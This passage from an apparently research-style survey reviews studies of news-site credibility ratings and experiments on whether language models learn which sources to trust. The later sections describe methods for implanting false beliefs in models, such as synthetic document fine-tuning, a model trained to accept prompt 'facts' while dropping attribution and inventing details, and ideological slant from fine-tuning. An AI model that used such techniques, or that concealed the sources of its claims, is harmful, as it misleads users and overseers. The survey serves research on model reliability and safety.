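Links and sharing patterns offer a way to rate sites that no one has reviewed. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, studied 24,658 English-language chats on the messaging app Telegram. They connected two news sites if they appeared in the same chats more often than their popularity would predict. The ratings of connected sites were modestly correlated (0.22).

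Keßler and colleagues then trained programs to sort sites into unreliable, questionable and reliable. A program that used only the text of the sites' articles was right 55% of the time, compared with 36% for random guessing. Adding the network raised accuracy to 63%, but the program still missed 70 of the 171 unreliable sites in the test. The correct answers came from existing expert ratings, so such a program can extend those ratings to new sites, but the test can't show that it corrects mistakes in them.

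### How far the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also combined the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 domains. Reuters gets 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Infowars 0.05 and the alternative health site Natural News 0.00.

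Raters agree less about some of the sites in between. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, got 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers. The raters also use their scales differently. About 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated fall below 0.60, NewsGuard's cutoff, compared with 29% of the sites Ad Fontes Media rated. Some of that gap exists because the raters chose different sites, but a researcher who applied the same cutoff to every list would still get very different amounts of "misinformation".

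Site ratings from different sources can agree closely when they only sort sites into pass or fail. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) compares NewsGuard with a separate list of 4,767 domains, 1,677 of which NewsGuard had also rated. Their agreement on which sites were untrustworthy had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

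The agreement among the six lists is weaker evidence than it would be if they were all independent. Two of them draw on earlier work: the Iffy.news index takes its sites from MBFC, and the list of 4,767 domains was compiled from earlier lists. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all the raters would remain in the combined score. Even so, the agreement makes it unlikely that the ratings mostly reflect one organization's preferences.

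Language models can partly reproduce these ratings from a web address alone. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if they did not know the site. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' combined scores and 0.79 with one another. Any two models agreed more closely with each other (at least 0.60) than either did with the experts (at most 0.55). The models probably learned from much of the same web text, so a second model's rating of a site adds little to the first.

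Only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. Within each company's range, the larger models more often labeled a site as unfamiliar, and the smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site. A model that makes this mistake would judge a claim about Lyme disease by the reputation of an animal rights organization.

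By default, all nine models also showed a liberal bias in rating US sources. Telling a model to identify as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings toward sources that party's supporters prefer. Developers have since replaced these 2024 models with much stronger ones, which may know more sites and make fewer errors. But greater knowledge might not remove the bias if the bias comes from how people write about the outlets.

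### Accurate articles that support misleading narratives

Even a correct rating can be a poor guide to how people use an article. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) looked for recontextualization on a large scale in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They asked whether people who share unreliable news also pick out articles from reliable outlets that fit the same stories.

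One of their illustrations is a Washington Post article from November 2022, originally headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was accurate, but this is what one would expect when most people have taken an effective vaccine. If 90% of a million people were vaccinated, and the vaccine cut the risk of death from 100 in 100,000 to 20 in 100,000, there would be 180 deaths among the vaccinated and 100 among the unvaccinated. Vaccinated people would make up 64% of the deaths even though the vaccine prevented four out of five deaths among those who took it.

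For the main study, Goel and colleagues used a panel of more than 1.6 million US Twitter users. They had matched each user's name and location to voter records to help ensure that the accounts belonged to real people. They kept the roughly 420,000 news articles that at least 20 panel members had shared between May 2018 and November 2021. About 24,000 of these came from 276 sites that, according to NewsGuard, regularly publish false content. Goel and colleagues call these articles fake news and treat the other sites as reliable.

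They then gave each pair of articles, one fake and one reliable, a co-sharing score. The score is high if more people shared both articles than the popularity of each would predict. For example, ten people sharing both gives a higher score if each article had 20 to 30 sharers than if each had 200 to 300. A mainstream article counted as co-shared if it belonged to a pair in the top 1% of scores, and about 91,000 articles did.

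The control group was about 51,000 articles from the same outlets that had no pair in the top 5%. Goel and colleagues did not match each co-shared article with a control on the same subject, so the two groups may differ in subject as well as in who shared them.

To compare the articles' content, they used software that extracts short statements of who did what to whom:

1. The software splits each article into sentences and finds the actor, the action and the thing acted on.
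2. It groups different names for the same thing, so that "flu vaccine", "Gardasil" and "Zostavax" can all become "vaccine".
3. It writes the result as a short label. A sentence about the Zostavax vaccine causing people to develop shingles becomes "vaccine cause shingles".

The software doesn't group verbs, because that might combine "vaccine harms children" with "vaccine helps children". Goel and colleagues ran it with both broad and narrow groups of names. They collected the labels that recurred most often in fake news and all the labels from 21,109 claims that fact-checkers had judged false. They call these "potentially misleading narratives", because a label such as "vaccines harm people" can appear in true statements as well as false ones.

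Co-shared articles contained 0.94 of these narratives on average, against 0.58 for the controls. As a share of all the narratives in an article, the figures were 2.2% and 1.3%. The difference is clear in such a large sample, but it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two groups therefore overlap too heavily for the number of these narratives alone to show which group a particular article belongs to.

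Goel and colleagues also ran 18 statistical tests with different sets of narratives and outlets, and in 17 of them the narratives were significantly more common in co-shared articles. The exception used broad labels from fact-checked false claims and only the outlets that NewsGuard considers trustworthy. The effects were large for narratives that recur in fake news (0.58 to 0.75 on a standardized scale) and much smaller for those from false claims (0.002 to 0.38). The narratives from false claims are more closely connected to falsehood, so their smaller effects suggest that some of the overlap comes from shared subjects and vocabulary.

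The label "russian hack dnc" was one of the three most frequent narrow labels that appeared in misinformation and co-shared articles but not in the controls. US investigators found that Russia did hack the Democratic National Committee. Some sentences under this label assert the hack and others dispute it. The software also processes each sentence separately, so a claim still counts toward the label even if the article refutes it in the next sentence.

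After Goel and colleagues accounted for the political leaning of each article's audience, the odds of containing a potentially misleading narrative were still 1.24 times as high for co-shared articles as for controls. Without this adjustment, the difference might simply reflect conservative readers sharing both fake news and conservative mainstream articles because they agree with them.

Two case studies show how people who had shared fake news used particular Washington Post articles. Among people who had shared fake news about vaccines, the second most shared of the Post's 444 articles on vaccines had a headline reporting that three-fourths of the people infected in a Massachusetts outbreak were vaccinated, but that few needed hospital care. Among people who had shared fake news about voter fraud, the Post's most popular article on the subject was a history piece headlined "Mail-in ballots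 were part of a plot to deny Lincoln reelection in 1864".

Some users pointed to the outlet's reputation. One cited a 2012 New York Times article about faulty mail-in ballots with the words "Even The NY Times agreed". Others shared reports of real, isolated fraud cases as if they proved that fraud was widespread. Goel and colleagues searched for articles that might be used this way, so their examples illustrate how recontextualization works but not how common it is. Of the nine vaccine articles they examined, four had no obvious misleading use.

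The co-shared articles from mainstream outlets also had a larger potential audience. An average of 121 panel members shared each one, against 58 for each fake news article. People who shared only the co-shared mainstream articles averaged 45 followers, against 23 for people who shared only fake news. These figures don't show how many people saw a misleading interpretation, because many of the 121 may have shared the article simply as news.

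Co-sharing cannot establish intent, because someone may share a false article about vaccines in 2019 and an accurate one in 2021 simply out of interest in vaccines. Goel and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that people strategically repurpose mainstream news, but their main analysis did not include what users wrote when they shared an article. They also checked whether users were sharing articles to criticize them. In a random sample of 100 tweets that linked to trustworthy outlets, from users who had shared at least five fake news articles, annotators found only three that criticized the article.

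The data also do not cover readers' beliefs. Measuring those would require asking people what they concluded from the headline, or comparing the beliefs of people who saw it with those of similar people who did not.

A more accurate rating of the Washington Post would not help a language model handle the headline about covid deaths, because the headline's claim is true and only the anti-vaccine conclusion drawn from it is unsupported.

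### Propaganda narratives on sites outside the blocklists

The reverse problem is a doubtful message on a site with no bad reputation. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) studied this by collecting search results on 20 narratives that recur in Russian state media, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly harm Europe. They wrote a neutral query and a propagandistic query for each narrative, translated them into nine languages, and ran them on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in January 2024.

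They drew a sample of 2,183 usable documents from the results. Two annotators read each document and decided whether it supported the narrative. A third settled disagreements. They were told to judge the content, not the source. Documents that reported a narrative neutrally, argued against it or presented both sides counted as not supporting it.

The annotators found support in 388 documents, or 18%. Tonneau and colleagues then tested how many of these a blocklist would have caught. They merged four public lists of propaganda sites and predicted that every document from a listed site supported the narrative. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

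| | Supports the narrative | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| On the blocklist | 137 | 183 |
| Not on the blocklist | 251 | 1,612 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that really support the narrative, here 137 of 320, or 43%. Recall is the share of supporting documents that the blocklist flags, 137 of 388, or 35%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

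The blocklist's F1 score is 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a method can't get a high score by flagging everything or by flagging only a few obvious cases. Accuracy would be misleading here because a program that never flagged anything would classify 82% of the documents correctly, while the blocklist classifies 80% correctly.

The blocklist's recall was 69% for Russian-language documents and only 4% for German ones. It missed, for example, a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had hurt Europe instead. Blocklists are also slow to add new sites, such as those of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network.

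Tonneau and colleagues report that 69% of the missed documents were on "mainstream" news, government, international organization or fact-checking sites. This is weaker evidence against reputation than it appears, because about 158 of those 173 documents were on sites classified as news outlets, a category that includes any news site, whatever its quality. Some of these may have been obscure sites with poor reputations that the four lists omitted. The taz commentary shows that the sites included well-known newspapers, but it doesn't show how many of the 173 documents came from outlets with good ratings.

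A page can also support a propaganda narrative without making a false claim. The 20 narratives include the claim that Ukraine is not a state, but also the claim that European foreign policy has double standards, which many critics of Russia would accept. A commentator can reach the same conclusion as the Kremlin independently and with accurate evidence. A model that rejected such an argument merely because Russian state media also make it would commit the genetic fallacy.

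Classifying documents by their text worked better than classifying them by their source. Tonneau and colleagues trained three conventional classifiers on the annotated documents. They also gave four language models the text of each document, without a source label, along with a question such as whether sanctions mainly harm the EU. The table gives results for documents in their original languages. SetFit was the best of the trained classifiers.

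| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| SetFit | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The other two classifiers scored 0.48 and 0.49. All three were trained on few supporting documents and read only the first 512 tokens of each document. The language models kept most of their advantage when Tonneau and colleagues limited two of them to the same length, so the shortage of examples more likely explains the classifiers' lower scores.

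The smaller language models flagged too many documents because they mistook topical relevance for endorsement. An article about Russia's law against "gay propaganda" can describe the government's claim that the law protects children without agreeing with it, but the models often treated such articles as supporting the claim. A model that judged sources this way would penalize journalists who report on propaganda and fact-checkers who refute it, since both have to describe it.

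People find the distinction difficult too. The annotators needed a third opinion on 16% of the documents, and the third annotator chose "does not support" in 62% of those cases. Agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54), so some of the models' apparent errors may come from questionable labels. Tonneau and colleagues also used one fixed prompt without trying to improve it, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so the scores are probably lower than the best now possible.

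### What a domain rating adds to the evidence for one claim

In SWARM, about 35% of the supporting documents came from blocklisted sites, compared with 10% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Finding a document's site on the list raises the probability that it supports the narrative from 18% to 43%, while not finding it there lowers the probability only to 13%. The list is therefore informative, but more than half of the documents it flags do not support the narrative. Developers who remove listed sites from training data, a practice covered with the curation studies, would lose those documents as well.

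A model cannot do the same calculation for the truth of a claim, because neither Goel and colleagues nor Tonneau and colleagues measured how often individual claims are true on sites with different ratings. They counted narratives and judged support for them. A NewsGuard score of 60 does not mean that 60% of a site's claims are true. To convert scores into values of r, researchers would have to check random samples of claims from sites at each level and report the results separately for subjects such as health, politics and sport. They would also need to know how often unreliable sites make the same claims regardless of whether they are true.

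Until someone does this, a rating is only a rough starting point. It matters most when the model cannot judge a claim by its content. A very low rating is then a good reason to look for confirmation before repeating the claim. The difference between scores of 0.53 and 0.59 means much less, since raters disagree by more than that about many sites.

A site's rating can also mislead when the content came from another source. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often republish articles from better ones such as the Associated Press. A model that applied the republishing site's rating to a faithful copy would trust the article too little. A model could also trust a false claim too much because a reputable outlet quoted it, as in the New York Times story about the Iraqi defector. Goel and colleagues found two mainstream articles that quoted false claims of fraud in mail-in voting without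 correcting them.

Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* draw on assessments of both whole domains and individual web addresses, but each domain still gets a single score. Even a good average would be nearly useless for sites where anyone can publish. Lin and colleagues excluded YouTube, Facebook and Medium from their comparisons because people do not usually consider them news sites. Keßler and colleagues left out social media and video platforms because content on a single platform varies too much for one score to describe.

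## Training experiments: whether models learn which sources to believe

Site ratings come from people who compare a site's pages with other evidence. A language model might arrive at something similar on its own. Learning a site's statements helps the model predict other documents if those statements usually agree with the rest of the training text, but not if they usually conflict with it. Training favors whatever improves prediction, so it could lead the model to make more use of sites that usually agree with the rest.

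This process would favor sources that agree with other text, even when they are wrong. A site that repeats a popular myth could look reliable because it agrees with a lot of web text.

Testing the idea with real outlets is hard because a model that favors Reuters may simply have learned from other pages that Reuters has a good reputation. A clean test needs sources the model has never encountered.

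### Two random tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings as the sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023). "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it is "implicit" here because nobody programmed the model to do it. The researchers ran the experiments on Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

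The training data described 4,000 famous people, half of them women. There were six facts about each: gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. For most of the people, a random alias replaced the name. The model then saw two kinds of text, always as separate examples:

- Questions and answers about an alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".
- Definitions that link an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a random six-character tag that stands for the source.

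In stage one, definitions under the reliable tag always matched the answers, and definitions under the unreliable tag never did. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra under the reliable tag, the answers described a queen of the right period. Under the unreliable tag, abc might be defined as Socrates while the answers described someone who lived in the UK. Each tag was used for definitions of 1,000 people.

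Stage two contained only definitions, all for new people and new aliases. The definitions for 320 people carried the reliable tag, those for another 320 carried the unreliable tag, and those for a further 320 carried a tag the model had never seen. Nothing in stage two showed which definitions were right, so if the model treated the two familiar tags differently, it must have learned to do so in stage one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, with new tags, aliases and groups of people each time.

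After stage two, the model correctly answered more questions about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag than about people whose definitions carried the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences in learning "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. During training, the model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it seems to have memorized both but made more use of the reliable kind.

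The scoring counted every stage-two definition as correct, including those under the unreliable tag. The model therefore made less use of some correct statements because of their source. That isn't over-discounting as this report defines it, because the statements had no other support and every earlier definition under that tag had been wrong.

The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in a second dataset about films and books, and in an image-recognition program. These models were small even by 2023 standards, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

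### Where the tags led the model astray

After stage one, the model did slightly worse on people with false definitions than on people with no definition. It had partly absorbed the false statements, even though its training data contradicted them. A reader who knows that a source has been wrong 1,000 times out of 1,000 should give its definitions no positive weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the model simply associates words that appear close together.

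When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from the unseen tag, which had no record, than on those from the reliable tag, which had a perfect one. The model therefore can't have been following a simple estimate of reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. When they merged the two stages into a single training run, the model did better on definitions from the reliable tag.

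The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed definitions based on whether they fitted the answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. The model was therefore making credulity errors and over-discounting at the same time.

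Enough direct evidence can make definitions unnecessary. In a simpler version of the experiment, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and a very small model was trained from scratch on 12 questions about each alias. With more questions per alias, the model easily reached 99% accuracy, and correct definitions no longer made a difference. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that good evidence screens off authority.

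Another version put each definition directly in front of the question, as a retrieval system would. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, and it did the same for new aliases. This is a different skill from absorbing less of a doubtful statement during training, and this version produced no lasting change in how the model learned.

### How ordinary training could produce the effect

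One proposed mechanism involves gradients, the parameter changes that would most quickly improve the model's prediction on an example. If the gradient from a definition points in much the same direction as the gradient from a question about the same person, learning the definition also improves the answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured gradient alignment after stage one, before the model had seen any stage-two definitions. Gradients from definitions under the reliable tag were better aligned with those from the matching questions. Earlier research suggests that the usual training method, which updates the model after each small batch of examples, favors parameter settings where gradients align. Larger batches weaken this tendency, and in these experiments they also weakened the effect of the tags. With nearly all the data in one batch, the tags effectively stopped having an effect.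 But the model also did worse on everything else, so the test doesn't show whether this tendency explains the effect of the tags.

A second hypothesis is that the model stores definitions from the two tags differently and learns to retrieve only those from the reliable tag. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity while it processed a question. The classifier failed in the standard setup, so the model is unlikely to recall the tag when it answers. If larger models work the same way, a source's reputation could affect how much a model learns from a page without the model being able to report where a claim came from.

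The tags may also have come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation useful but don't think it would have predicted the results. They tried a version without stage one, replacing the tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model linked aliases to names better after "is" statements than after "is not" statements, but it was no better at answering questions about attributes such as the person's country. If plain negation has so little effect, a page that quotes a rumor to deny it might partly teach a model the rumor.

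### Famous institutions in synthetic documents

If models learn to trust sources, putting a respected name on a false claim should make a model absorb it more readily. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this as part of a study of synthetic document fine-tuning. They taught 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F, when it is 350°F.

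For each claim, the researchers started from a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The training set also contained 40,000 ordinary web documents, because without them the trained model tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations.

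Slocum and colleagues treat a claim as believed if the model applies it in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. For a model with the cake claim, the related tasks might include writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the implanted claims did well on these three measures. Telling models that they had just learned something false, and asking them to reason from first principles, reduced belief only slightly.

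Claims taught in training were less robust when they contradicted basic science. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

To test credibility, Slocum and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, revise the finished documents in four ways:

- It replaced fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones.
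- It replaced them with other believable fictional ones.
- It removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility.
- It replaced technical language with everyday language.

The first three changes did not affect how often the model's answers matched the false claim. Rewriting the documents in everyday language lowered the rate on some tests, especially one that confronted the model with highly technical descriptions. This is only weak evidence that technical authority matters, because the rewriting often also made the documents more generic.

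Other features had much larger effects. In a separate comparison, Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contained inconsistencies, vague references to the claim and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent or stating the claim more directly substantially increased models' belief in the claim. Making the documents more realistic had a much smaller effect.

With the total held at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document greatly increased how often the model applied the claim to related problems, but barely changed its answers to direct questions.

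The model's prior knowledge also strongly influenced what it came to believe. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in belief among the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted belief less well.

### Whether the two results conflict

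The tag experiment suggests that models learn which sources to trust, while the document experiment suggests that a source's credibility hardly matters. But in the document experiment, every document supported the same false claim, whichever institution it named, so the model got no new evidence about which institutions were reliable.

The model could still have learned sources' reputations in pretraining. Naming famous institutions did not increase belief, which is some evidence that such reputations have little effect on what a model absorbs. The evidence is not strong, because the revised versions used only famous names, plausible invented names or no names. The experiment can therefore show whether prestige increases belief, but not whether attributing the claim to a disreputable source such as Infowars would have reduced it.

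The number of documents may also have hidden a difference. With sources as poor as the one in the earlier Bayesian example, twenty independent assertions would raise a claim's probability from 0.30 to above 0.999. A model that treats thousands of documents as separate evidence will therefore become nearly certain of the claim whether the sources are good or bad. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically adopted false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a comparison near that range might have been more sensitive. Still, everyday language lowered some scores, so the model was not completely certain on every test.

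The labels also took different forms. In the tag experiment, the source was a short string at the start of a short statement, and it was the only clue to the statement's reliability. In the synthetic documents, which look more like ordinary web text, the names were scattered through hundreds of words.

A better comparison would combine the two designs. Researchers could first give several invented outlets different accuracy records, then have the outlets contradict each other about new claims in a small number of realistic articles.

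### Repetition without a source label

A model can also absorb a false claim simply because it keeps appearing. People rate a statement as more likely to be true after seeing it several times, even when they know it is false, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) looked for a similar effect in continued pretraining, which updates an existing model with new text.

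The researchers paired well-established facts with plausible false alternatives, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck. They wrote both versions of each fact in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, academic papers, forum posts and social media, then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 52 of these pairs.

For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers:

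preference = log P(correct answer) − log P(false answer)

A negative value means that the model prefers the false answer. They also recorded which answer the model actually wrote.

| Share of training passages with the false version | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, and about 64% for the largest model |

At most levels of exposure, between 25% and 35% of the answers matched neither version, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones, and the models did not simply become less certain. On a given question, a model often kept its original preference for a long time, then switched within a short stretch of training.

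At 50%, the models had seen the true and false versions equally often in the new text but gave the false answer less than a third of the time, so their earlier knowledge probably gave them some protection. It gave them little when nearly all the new text was false, and the largest model was the most affected at the highest exposures.

These experiments were harsher than a normal update because the models trained only on passages about the chosen facts, with no ordinary web pages mixed in. After long training, some models could no longer explain their false answers and fell into repetitive loops, and scores on a test of common sense dropped sharply. Some of the errors may therefore come from general damage to the model.

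The design also gave the models no way to learn which sources to distrust, because both versions of each fact appeared in every style and the passages had no source labels. Training treated the same false claim in five styles as five separate pieces of evidence.

### Training a model to trust a label

Developers can also train a model to trust a label more than it should. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that would accept any statement placed in a "facts" field at the start of its prompt. Safety researchers could use such a model to study how AI systems behave under false beliefs without training a new model for each belief.

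The training data included thousands of false facts and several hundred documents that treated each one as true. In each example, Qwen3-8B was given a field stating a fact, followed by a document consistent with it. Training updated the model based only on its predictions of the document. The field was a reliable guide to the document's content, so the model learned to rely on it.

Sutradhar and Roger then put new false facts in the field. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the field or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false facts from two public datasets, the rate also rose with more training facts but stayed lower.

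The 9% figure overstates how skeptical the original model was. In a related test it went along with the false fact in 30% of its responses, but in most of those it said the information came from the prompt, which lets a user decide whether to trust the source. Much of the training's effect was to remove this attribution. The trained model invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated.

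The new beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. When a user objected twice and cited authoritative sources, the model more often gave up the false fact. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate, though they caution that it may only have taught the model to stop citing the field.

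Whether a false fact stayed tied to its label depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model. At the lowest of three rates, belief rose only when the fact was in the field. At both higher rates, the model also asserted the false fact without the field. Labeling doubtful text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep the text's claims separate from everything else, which matters for the labeling policies covered with the curation studies.

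### Source labels in pretraining

The experiments described so far changed existing models. Metadata conditioning instead adds labels during pretraining, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. The early evidence for this method came from artificial data.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model had stored. They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", meaning biographies drawn from a separate group of 100 million people.

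With 100 exposures to each useful fact, junk data could reduce how much useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures, the model stored as much despite the junk as it had after 100 exposures without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

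But the junk wasn't false. It described random people in the same way as the useful text, but so many of them that the same person rarely appeared twice. The token marked facts that would be repeated. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the junk with 1,000 endlessly repeated biographies, it did no harm, even without the token. Training in this setup could therefore treat a site that kept repeating the same invented facts as useful.

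The next year, Gao and colleagues tried real web addresses, putting the site's domain above each document for the first 90% of training. They used plain text for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 across ten tests. Standard training reached 55.7 with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. The plain-text stage was essential, because a model trained only on labeled text averaged 50.3 when tested without labels.

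Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string, and the average stayed at 56.7. The model can't connect a random string with a page that describes Infowars as unreliable, so it learns only that certain documents belong together. Topic labels written by another model worked almost as well. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or that the labels may just help it organize what it learns, without any judgment of quality. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

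*URLs Help, Topics Guide*, which used full web addresses and a different dataset, also found that models trained with addresses needed less data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average score of a standard model trained on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion. The advantage appeared when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7) but nearly disappeared without them (46.9 against 46.7). The study did not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' schedule, possibly because it used different data, models and tests.

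*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports an experiment with artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they inferred these properties equally well and did better on the task itself. A model that has always had labels may get less practice at identifying the kind of text without them, which would explain why it does worse with short prompts. If the same applies to reliability, labels could make a model worse at judging a short, unlabeled claim.

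*Beyond URLs* compared more kinds of label, with the same model size and 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over nine tests.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score to one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 |

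The detailed quality scores also let a model match the standard one with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Rounding the scores to three levels removed the benefit, and combining the detailed scores with web addresses gave no further saving. The scores are a program's estimates of educational value, not accuracy. Part of the benefit of a web address may come from its ending, which often summarizes the page and makes the following text easier to predict, rather than from the source it identifies.

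The same study tested putting the label after the document, so the model had to predict it from the text. With three-level quality scores, a model trained this way matched the standard model after 80 billion tokens. This arrangement has some appeal for source reliability because it trains a model to judge a document by its contents. But if the label is the site's rating, the model would also learn to predict a poor rating for accurate articles on poorly rated sites.

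### Learning from a source and believing it

Better scores on these tests show that labeled training taught the models more, or taught them faster, but not that the models became less likely to accept false claims from poor sources. The closest measurement of that is Gao and colleagues' result on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 with standard training to 38.5 with domain labels. However, selecting better data and training on more text without labels each raised it to 37.8. With one training run for each method and at most 1,000 questions, chance could account for much of the gain.

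Gao and colleagues also changed the web address in the prompt after training. On a set of common-sense questions without worked examples, their model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com and 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan. So the model had learned that different sites contain different kinds of text. But this doesn't show that it treats claims on 4chan as false, because it may only be predicting what a 4chan page would probably say next.

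To measure disbelief, researchers would need to plant a new false claim only on sites that had often been wrong, and a new true claim only on other sites with the same poor record. They could then train one model with the sites' addresses and one without, and ask both about the claims with no address in the prompt. The false claim would test whether the models are too credulous. Evidence elsewhere in the training text would support the true claim, so it would test whether they discount unreliable sites too heavily.

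## Fine-tuning experiments: whether models pick up a slant from true statements

A model can learn every statement in a slanted text correctly and still change in ways that none of the statements justifies. For example, training on accurate answers about tax policy might make it take a harsher stance on crime. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a small number of openly political examples about one topic shifted its answers on unrelated topics. Later experiments used text that would probably pass a fact-check.

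### Economics answers with a slant

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used a language model to write three answers to each of 200 economics questions, one leaning right, one leaning left and one balanced, all in dry academic prose. One question was about what a government should tax, and an economist could defend either of the slanted answers. The main point of the right-leaning one is that taxes on capital income do a lot of economic damage, while the left-leaning one emphasizes that capital income is concentrated among the rich.

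The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on each set of answers. They then asked the copies about subjects absent from the training data, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The table shows how far the average score moved from the original model's.

| Subject | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
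| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

All these shifts are statistically significant. The right-trained model shifted at least as much on crime as on new economics questions (−0.23). Answers to 46 control questions about hobbies and games, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original.

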